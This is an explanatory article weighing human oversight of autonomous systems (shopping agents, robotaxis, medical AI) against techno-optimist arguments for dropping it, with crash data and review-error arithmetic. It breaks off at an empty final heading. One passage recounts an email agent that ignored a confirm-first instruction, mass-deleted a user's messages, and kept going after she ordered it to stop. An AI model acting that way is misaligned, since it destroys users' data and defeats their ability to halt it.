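# Meaningful human oversight of autonomous systems, and the techno-optimist case for doing without it

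## What human oversight and techno-optimism mean

Human oversight means watching a machine that acts on its own and stepping in to prevent or limit harm. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and weapons. The same questions now apply to software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans and spends people's money. Many researchers and lawmakers want a person to keep this role. Techno-optimists, who expect faster and freer use of machines to do more good than restraint, doubt that requiring an overseer is worth the delay and cost.

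A shopping agent shows what is at stake. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their uses. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Since November, some American subscribers have also been able to let a dot buy things. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a stand-in card number only after this approval, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real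 one.

Several parties could stop a bad purchase. The user can refuse it or pause the dot. The seller can turn the agent away, as Amazon does and United Airlines has said it will. A fraud system can decline the payment.

Users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective toaster. It is less clear who is responsible if the agent picks the wrong toaster and the user approves it without looking. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, which could help or hurt the user in a dispute. When Visa and OpenAI announced a payments deal in June, Quartz (2026) reported that banks also worry about who is responsible for fraud if an agent uses a cardholder's account.

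### The basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular action is autonomous than whether a whole machine is. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, imagine a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to intervene. Similarly, a dot searches and compares by itself but, for now, stops at the checkout.

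A machine rule is a limit or instruction that someone builds into a system to apply without human judgment at the time. The spending caps and merchant restrictions described in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) are machine rules. A person chose the spending cap, perhaps months ago, but nobody checks each purchase against it.

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce harm from it. A colleague who happens to notice something odd is not doing oversight, because they were not assigned to it. An overseer is anyone assigned this work, whether or not they have the means to do it well. Baum and Laux reserve the term for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to reduce the risk substantially. The looser definition is more useful here because many of the difficulties involve people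 who have the job but lack the means.

### Three arrangements, and why presence is not enough

The most cautious arrangement requires a person to approve each action before the system takes it. Engineers call this person a "human in the loop", and Baum and Laux compare the role to a gate. A looser arrangement lets the system act while a person monitors it and can interrupt. This person is a "human on the loop", a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch.

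If the person overseeing purchases falls asleep, a gate blocks every purchase, while a switch lets them all through. A widely used scale of automation, published in 2000, puts the gate at level five, where the computer acts if the human approves, and the switch at level six, where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this small step on the scale hides a change in kind, and they seem right, because the human's silence prevents the action at level five but allows it at level six.

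In the third arrangement, a person sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results afterwards, but does not supervise the system while it acts. The person can tighten the rules later but cannot stop a purchase as it happens. This arrangement can handle systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to follow. Baum and Laux add that setting limits counts as continuing human involvement, rather than just design, only if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

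One product can combine these arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the owner gives the dot a goal, chooses what it may do on its own, reviews its work and can pause it at any time. Purchases currently need the owner's approval, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand them over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would move purchases from the first arrangement to the third.

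A person in any of these positions may still be unable to intervene. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw on her email and had told it to confirm before acting. Instead, it began mass-deleting her messages and continued after she ordered it to stop, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounts. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote. She had to run to the computer where it was working. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

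Yue was a highly qualified overseer, she was watching, and she had asked for a gate, but that gate was only an instruction to the agent. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* adds that the agent had done well on a small test inbox. Yue believes the larger volume of data in her real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of a session to save space. This can drop instructions. A fingerprint check required before the payment network issues a card number is a more reliable machine rule because it does not depend on what the agent retains.

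A person can also have a working button and add nothing by pressing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow an example from the weapons literature of a human whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator is in the loop and causes the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. Baum and Laux go further and argue that requiring someone's approval never in itself makes that person an overseer, because approval is part of the process and oversight examines the process from outside. They accept that the same person can do both, but say that person would lose some critical distance. The disagreement is partly about words. For the owner of a dot, the approval screen is the obvious moment to catch a wrong purchase, and whether the owner reads it matters more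 than what the role is called. The distinction is still useful as a warning not to treat approvals as proof that somebody checked.

### A framework from 2026

The fullest recent attempt to say what oversight consists of is by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. It grew out of a seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025 that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. (Baum and Laux are both among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent of each other.)

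The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer includes the people who watch over the task layer, any tools that help them, and the rules and conditions they work under. The running example is detecting acute bleeding on head CT scans. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the images and decides what to do. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or an unnecessary intervention. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time. This layer also includes the time the hospital allows for reviewing the tool's outputs and the communication channels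 between front-line and senior staff.

Overseers work in a cycle. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act and intervene, and then they monitor what the intervention did. In the hospital the cycle runs at two speeds:

| Step | On a single scan | Across many scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | The radiologist detects a false alarm or a missed bleed | Dashboards summarise trends for the safety officer |
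| Assess | The radiologist judges that the error endangers the patient | The safety officer reviews the pattern and its clinical effects |
| Decide | The radiologist chooses to override the tool | A governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups |
| Intervene | The radiologist changes the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor |

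Gaube and colleagues call oversight of single outputs real-time oversight, because it can stop an error before it does harm. Systemic oversight uses aggregate results to change the tool, the staffing or the workflow and prevent future errors. They add compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts; their example is a hospital compliance officer who orders the tool retrained on the basis of patient reports. Each kind can catch problems the others miss. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time may never notice that the tool is slowly getting worse. A safety officer who reviews the aggregate results may notice, but only after the tool has misread some patients' scans.

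One person may fill several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool is often also its real-time overseer. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict of interest that also carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One remedy they propose is to give the systemic or compliance role to someone structurally independent.

Under the framework, monitoring requires overseers to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is available at that moment. Yue saw the deletions, understood them at once, and had authority over the inbox because it was hers. She lacked only an available intervention, a stop command that worked from where she was standing.

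On this account, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding version is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person must spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most ambitious version is synergy, where the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally so well that the person and system together do better than either would separately.

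This scheme is conceptual, and the evidence behind it is thin so far. The team turned it into a template and filled that in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring exercise revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other, so the template seems to help people think. Nobody has yet measured whether a hospital that adopts it misses fewer bleeds.

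### "Meaningful human control", from weapons to cars

A related phrase came out of the arms-control debate of the 2010s over weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise three objections from critics. First, robots of the near future would be unable to tell combatants from civilians or judge proportionate force. Second, letting a machine decide over life and death was wrong in itself, however well the machine performed. Third, it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime or a fatal accident.

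Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, condensed these worries into the principle that future weapons must preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, so that people remain in control of the relevant decisions and morally responsible for them. The phrase appealed partly because "control" sounded firmer than a vague "loop" and "meaningful" ruled out token gestures. Denmark told other governments that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and an open letter from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about a thousand researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. By November 2015, nine states wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

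The drawback was that nobody had defined the term. Some scholars thought the careful advance planning in existing NATO targeting procedures could supply enough control. Others insisted that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. This is much the same choice as setting a dot's limits in advance or approving each purchase, but with far more at stake.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory for civilian machines too. One of their opening examples is a driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode classified a large white truck as sky. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts (the tracking condition) and its results can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

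Oversight, which is an activity, is easily confused with meaningful human control, which is a standard. Roughly, a system meets that standard if it responds to human reasons and others can fairly hold a person responsible for what it does. A hospital can employ someone to oversee a system and still fall short of the standard. In principle, a system could also meet it with nobody watching at the time, if people had designed it well enough and accepted responsibility for the result.

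### What the two sides claim

Defenders of oversight argue that machines need it because their performance drifts, they break down in unfamiliar situations, and attackers manipulate their inputs. A system may also discriminate while working as designed. Technical safeguards catch some of these problems, and defenders want a person to handle the rest, including judgments about fairness that no accuracy score can settle. They also want someone to answer for the outcome. EU lawmakers adopted a version of this view in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The better defenders acknowledge that people fail too. Gaube and colleagues write that overseers miss errors and introduce new ones, and that badly designed oversight produces an "illusion of control" in which people carry responsibility without any power to prevent harm.

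Techno-optimism is a broad outlook on technology, and opposition to mandatory human oversight is only one part of it. Techno-optimists argue that once a system does a task well, requiring a human check delays the benefits, uses up attention and may make the results worse. If the machine is better at the task than the person, an override is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. A techno-optimist can still accept other safeguards, such as spending caps, testing before release and compensation for victims, and object only to requiring a person to monitor the system.

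Many people hold parts of both views. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that more autonomy can and should go together with human control. Gaube and colleagues expect AI to bring many benefits and concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact. Yue, who works on AI safety, gave the agent access to her real inbox after it had earned her trust on a test one. OpenAI advertises "a security check for every purchase" but also looks forward to a time when its customers will not want one.

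## The techno-optimist case for systems without overseers

Techno-optimists who oppose required human oversight rely on four arguments, each with its own premises.

- **Delay costs lives.** This assumes that the system already prevents more harm than it causes, and that the oversight requirement is what holds it back.
- **Machines already decide better than their reviewers.** This assumes that the machine's lead holds up in real use, and that reviewers cannot pick out its mistakes without spoiling too many of its good answers.
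- **Required review wastes scarce human time and keeps services from people who lack them.** This assumes that review takes up much of a scarce person's day, and that the people waiting have no better option.
- **Markets, liability and later correction control harm better than prior approval.** This assumes that somebody notices the harm, that somebody pays for it, and that money or a repair can put it right.

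### Delay costs lives

The best-known version of the delay argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, who published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, as quoted by 404 Media. He called deaths that a held-back AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples of what AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

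In the manifesto, Andreessen does not discuss who should monitor a system or when a person should step in. He also praises "joined human and machine intelligence", which he expects to greatly advance medicine, so both doctors who want to work alongside AI and investors who want to replace doctors can quote him. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

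A critic at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives AI could end. The second question is the stronger objection. Delaying a system that kills more people than it saves would save lives, and the blanket claim that "any deceleration" leads to deaths assumes there are no such systems. Techno-optimists therefore need to argue for each system separately, with evidence, and the best evidence so far is about robotaxis.

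### The robotaxi record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent study of their safety, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

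It was hard to count the same kind of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. For most of that period companies had to report any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

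| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
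| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower, possibly by chance |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher, possibly by chance |

The overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, but the Austin figure is based on few miles.

Waymo's own analysis, reported in September 2026, covers far more driving, with 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Cyclist injuries, which the IIHS sample was too small to measure, were down 86%. The company has an interest in the result, but it builds the figures from crash reports that others can check, and it published its method in peer-reviewed journals. It weights the human benchmark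 towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

Several things make the comparison more favorable to the robotaxis than it appears. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to correct for that. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe", and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low". By contrast, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected autonomous vehicles "to be flawless"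 while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

The IIHS data also cannot show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in the study period, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. Crash rates also leave out other problems, such as the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco's streets during a blackout.

Nobody compared Waymos with and without an overseer, which is the largest gap for this question. Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with an empty driver's seat, so no crash rate can be calculated for the supervised cars, which had 25 crashes. The study shows that Waymo's cars crash less than ordinary drivers, but not that having a trained person watch them would make them crash more. Even the driverless cars have some human support, since Waymo uses remote assistants.

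Still, Waymo's figures help quantify the delay argument. They imply that each million miles its cars drive in place of people avoids about three injury crashes. But not every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If, pessimistically, it takes two robotaxi miles to replace each human-driven mile, Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply 1.42 injury crashes per million human-driven miles replaced, rather than 0.71, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. The reduction would fall from 82% to about 64%, which is still large.

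So for this system, on these streets, a rule that put a person back in every driver's seat would probably lead to more injuries if it slowed the service down. But Waymo used human oversight to reach this point. It is now testing its newest vehicle, a Hyundai, with a specialist on board, and when it first removes the specialist in a new city, it carries only employees. Someone who takes the delay argument seriously can accept these precautions and any review of the results that doesn't delay the next ride.

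### Machines that decide better than their reviewers

A more direct argument against oversight is that the reviewer makes a good system worse. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued along related lines that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The most developed recent version of the argument is an article about medicine, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026.

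They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

1. drawing the relevant information out of a patient
2. working out the possible diagnoses
3. choosing tests
4. prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
5. managing chronic diseases

They expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. Once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they say, a doctor who stays in or on the loop to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

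In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 cases, it would get ten wrong. A doctor who caught half of those mistakes would fix five, but if the same doctor wrongly changed six of the 9,990 correct answers, patients would be worse off than with the AI alone. As evidence that this happens, the article cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human-AI teams. It also cites research on "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

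Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the studies behind the claim that AI is ahead:

- Physicians judged AMIE, a Google system, against other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE's questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for the physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
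- A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

The gaps are wide, but a doctor cut off from textbooks and colleagues makes a weak comparison, and the AI received most of the cases in tidy form. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, replied that the studies were not based on real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven". A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, similarly concludes from the wider literature that AI can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but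 that most studies use simulated vignettes and do not establish safety in real care. Emanuel and his co-authors concede the point about simulation. They add that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example in diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder, and that AI remains unpredictable under adversarial testing.

The sharper dispute is over who gathers the facts. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* is broadly hopeful about AI, pointed to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the laypeople in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms. When the script said "the worst headache of their life", one of them typed "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would not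 have made.

They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI chatted with each patient and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient with access to the AI's recommendations, and the physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is the best evidence in the exchange, because the AI collected the facts itself. But it is limited as evidence about oversight, because the study compared recommendations rather than patient outcomes, and the physicians were treating patients with the AI's advice available, which is a different job from checking that advice.

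Newer results favour AI even on messier material. A system called Mira reached 87.1% diagnostic accuracy on more than 500 emergency cases drawn from electronic health records, against 78.1% for a panel of physicians, according to NDTV. But health records contain what doctors and nurses already found out and wrote down. A commenter on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that the human reviewer adds nothing in such studies because someone has already made sure the case is true. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one checking whether the record describes the patient. The commenter once saw a live record that listed the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening.

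Sumant Ranji, a physician, bases his caution on medicine's decades of work on improving quality. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points to the traditional framework for assessing care, which separates structure, process and outcomes. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and most of the studies that Emanuel and his colleagues rely on don't go on to measure outcomes.

Physicians' bodies object on different grounds. The American College of Physicians wants AI "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that medicine is "an art". Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the AMA released a framework the same week that lists human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology among a doctor's lasting duties. This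 is a weak reply to the argument about accuracy because it does not show that a doctor's corrections help. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a better case. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and own the outcome, however accurate the AI becomes. Diagnostic scores cannot refute this claim because it is about responsibility, and it does not require the clinician to recheck every diagnosis.

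Three of the four authors have money or careers tied to the companies that would benefit. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company that his son Neal runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings. Prasad answers that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA has an interest too, because it represents the people whose work is at stake. These interests are a good reason to read the cited studies closely, and the studies offer weaker evidence than the article's confidence suggests.

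Emanuel and Baker-Butler also compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say would "still kill 70% more people" than Waymo. The IIHS data cannot support a figure for deaths, for the reason given above. More importantly, a person driving with some automatic help is using a different and weaker machine. The fair comparison would be between a Waymo with a supervisor and one without, and nobody has made it.

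If the article is right about all five tasks, it would be a mistake to have doctors approve or correct individual outputs on them. That would not rule out other kinds of oversight. A safety officer who tracks error rates and suspends a failing tool does not change individual diagnoses, so the arithmetic about wrongly changed answers does not apply to her. A techno-optimist could reply that machines will soon be better at that job too. They may be, but none of the studies described here tests this.

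### Scarce human time

The argument from scarcity is clearest where people wait for a professional. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025) recounts that Vinod Khosla predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make medical care almost free and let doctors provide five to ten times as much care, and that Bill Gates has said it will replace many doctors within ten years. In autumn 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reported that the consultancy McKinsey thinks AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made a similar case that same week, saying AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

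The insulin trial shows how review can do harm just by being slow. Patients under standard care wait for a clinician between adjustments, and they spent weeks longer on the wrong dose than those using the AI. The AI's advantage may have been daily availability rather than better knowledge. The trial had only sixteen patients in each group, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to many routine tasks. Robotaxis widen access in a similar way. Waymo quotes an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who says that blind riders in Houston can now hail a car confident that they can bring their guide dogs.

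The strength of the argument depends on how much work review takes. Approving every insulin adjustment would take a lot of a doctor's time, while approving a television purchase takes the owner of a shopping agent a few seconds and keeps nobody else waiting. Where approving every decision is burdensome, the argument doesn't rule out lighter review. A clinician can check a sample of cases, or only patients whose blood sugar leaves a set range. Khosla himself predicted in 2024 that there would still be doctors, caring for five to ten times as many patients.

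The premise that the people waiting have nothing better also needs scrutiny. Wachter expects AI-aided physicians to provide the top tier of care, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors reject the label because they think AI alone will be better. Patients without a doctor gain the most if they are right, but if they are wrong, those patients suffer the errors and are the least able to go elsewhere. Even then, AI could be better than no care at all, but showing that requires a comparison with the care these patients get now.

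### Correction afterwards instead of approval beforehand

In his manifesto, Andreessen also treats free markets as the most effective way to support technology, according to a second article in Fortune (2023). Applied to oversight, this idea means letting systems act, holding their owners responsible for harm, and fixing what goes wrong.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up. The bill would let states license companies to deliver medical care through AI, up to "Fully Autonomous AI" that diagnoses and prescribes without human supervision "for each distinct case". A new company would get a provisional licence for two years and stay licensed if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide within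 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on the basis of its sworn statement. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it, which is the usual basis for a malpractice claim. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

Even this bill keeps some oversight, because someone has to judge after two years whether the AI did as well as a prudent human. Its weak point is the 90-day default, which would let a company start treating patients before any official had examined its evidence. Mistakes would then be corrected only if someone noticed the harm later.

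Robotaxis show that correcting problems after they occur can work. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company stopped its driverless service that October. Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 vehicles for driving into freeway construction zones, a recall that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to. Both corrections came after dangerous behaviour on public roads, and Cruise's came after a serious injury. They also depended on people who could see what had happened. American companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to work out a crash rate. Without mileage, a regulator cannot tell whether a fleet has many crashes because it is dangerous or because it drives a lot. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that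 the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Medicine is further from meeting the premises. Unlike a crash, a wrong diagnosis may not show for years, and the patient may never connect the harm to it. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors themselves misdiagnose. He also listed regulation, liability and payment as problems to solve before wide use, and said "none of them are set up". epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that liability and regulation currently assume a supervising human. A techno-optimist cannot offer liability as the replacement for human review in medicine until there are rules on who is liable.

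This argument is strongest for harms that are visible, small and reversible, such as a shopping agent's duplicate order, and weakest for deaths and errors nobody detects. In every case, it relies on people who investigate afterwards and have the power to order a change. It is an argument against approving every action, and in some cases against approval before launch, but it requires more of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic and compliance oversight.

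### Optimists who want safeguards as well

Many enthusiasts for these systems, including Wachter, do not want to remove the safeguards. Walker and Gorenstein (2026), in *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'*, describe him as "cautiously optimistic" that AI will bring a golden age of medicine. He agrees with Emanuel that, given a prepared set of facts, AI will often outperform doctors, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way". He also expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a case from messy real-world facts, which many doctors had assumed would stay a human skill. He still finds the JAMA argument "too techno-optimistic", because it gives too little weight to what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment, and to the likelihood that patients will keep wanting it. He admits that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine this covers.

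Wachter also has concerns about relying on a human in the loop. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he repeats legal scholar Michelle Mello's question about whether it is fair to give a doctor that role when the AI has been right twenty times in a row and the doctor is the one who gets sued if it is wrong the next time.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin takes a similar position on robotaxis. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that he thinks policymakers must, given the safety data, move past simple resistance and plan for more autonomous vehicles. He also wants the federal government to verify companies' data independently and require them to report both crashes and miles. Unlike Wachter, who would keep a doctor with the patient, Slotkin proposes safeguards that don't put a human in the driver's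 seat.

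## When adding a person improves a system's decisions

Emanuel's example of a doctor who fixes five of an AI's mistakes but spoils six of its correct answers is one case of a general calculation. The calculation uses the system's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate, c), and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse (the wrongful override rate, f).

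After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed, e(1 − c), plus the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f. The new error rate is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. Over 10,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on how good the system was to begin with:

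| | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 500 | 100 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 270 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 770 (7.7%) | 394 (3.94%) |

A reviewer who performs equally well on both systems removes almost a quarter of the weaker system's errors but nearly doubles the stronger system's. Adding the reviewer reduces errors only when the system's own error rate is above f/(c + f), or about 5.7% here.

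A reviewer who is less accurate than a system can still improve its decisions, but only by choosing well which answers to change. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer 10%, approving every answer leaves the error rate at 5%, while ignoring the system and answering every case afresh raises it to 10%.

Errors rarely do equal harm, although the calculation so far has treated them as if they did. A missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. Suppose a wrongful override does one unit of harm and a missed error does 50. Without review, the system that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors, which do 10,000 units of harm. With review, the 100 errors that remain do 5,000 units and the wrongful overrides do 294, for a total of 5,294. Review therefore reduces total harm, even though it nearly doubles the number of errors. It does so as soon as a missed error is about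 three times as harmful as a wrongful override.

The value of the reviewer's time must be subtracted from that gain. In this example the gain is about 0.47 units per decision, so review stops being worthwhile if the time spent checking one decision is worth more than about half the loss from a wrongful override.

### Catch rates change with the system

A study of face recognition suggests that a reviewer's catch rate, measured once, won't hold as the system improves. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of portraits to 801 untrained volunteers and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom a commercial algorithm had rated as similar enough to match, and three pairs that showed the same person.

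The owner of such a system chooses how similar two faces must be to count as a match. At the loosest setting in the study, the algorithms wrongly matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the volunteers caught about 91% of these false matches. At the strictest setting, the algorithms wrongly matched between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs, and the volunteers caught only 79%. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are close lookalikes, whom people also struggle to tell apart. The rate at which volunteers missed false matches also varied almost twofold among four algorithms with similar accuracy.

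The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, a wrongful override rate of 33%. With the strict setting's catch rate, review would then reduce total errors only if at least about 30% of the system's matches were false. If 1% were false, review would be worthwhile only if a false match were at least about 41 times as harmful as a rejected true one. That is plausible when a false match leads to a wrongful arrest and a rejection only leads to another check.

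These numbers probably overstate wrongful overrides. The researchers picked the hardest true matches, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". They also counted "I am not sure" as "different". But the numbers may also overstate how well people catch errors, because the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. At a real checkpoint, the reviewer often knows the algorithm's decision and may go along with it.

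### What the experiments found

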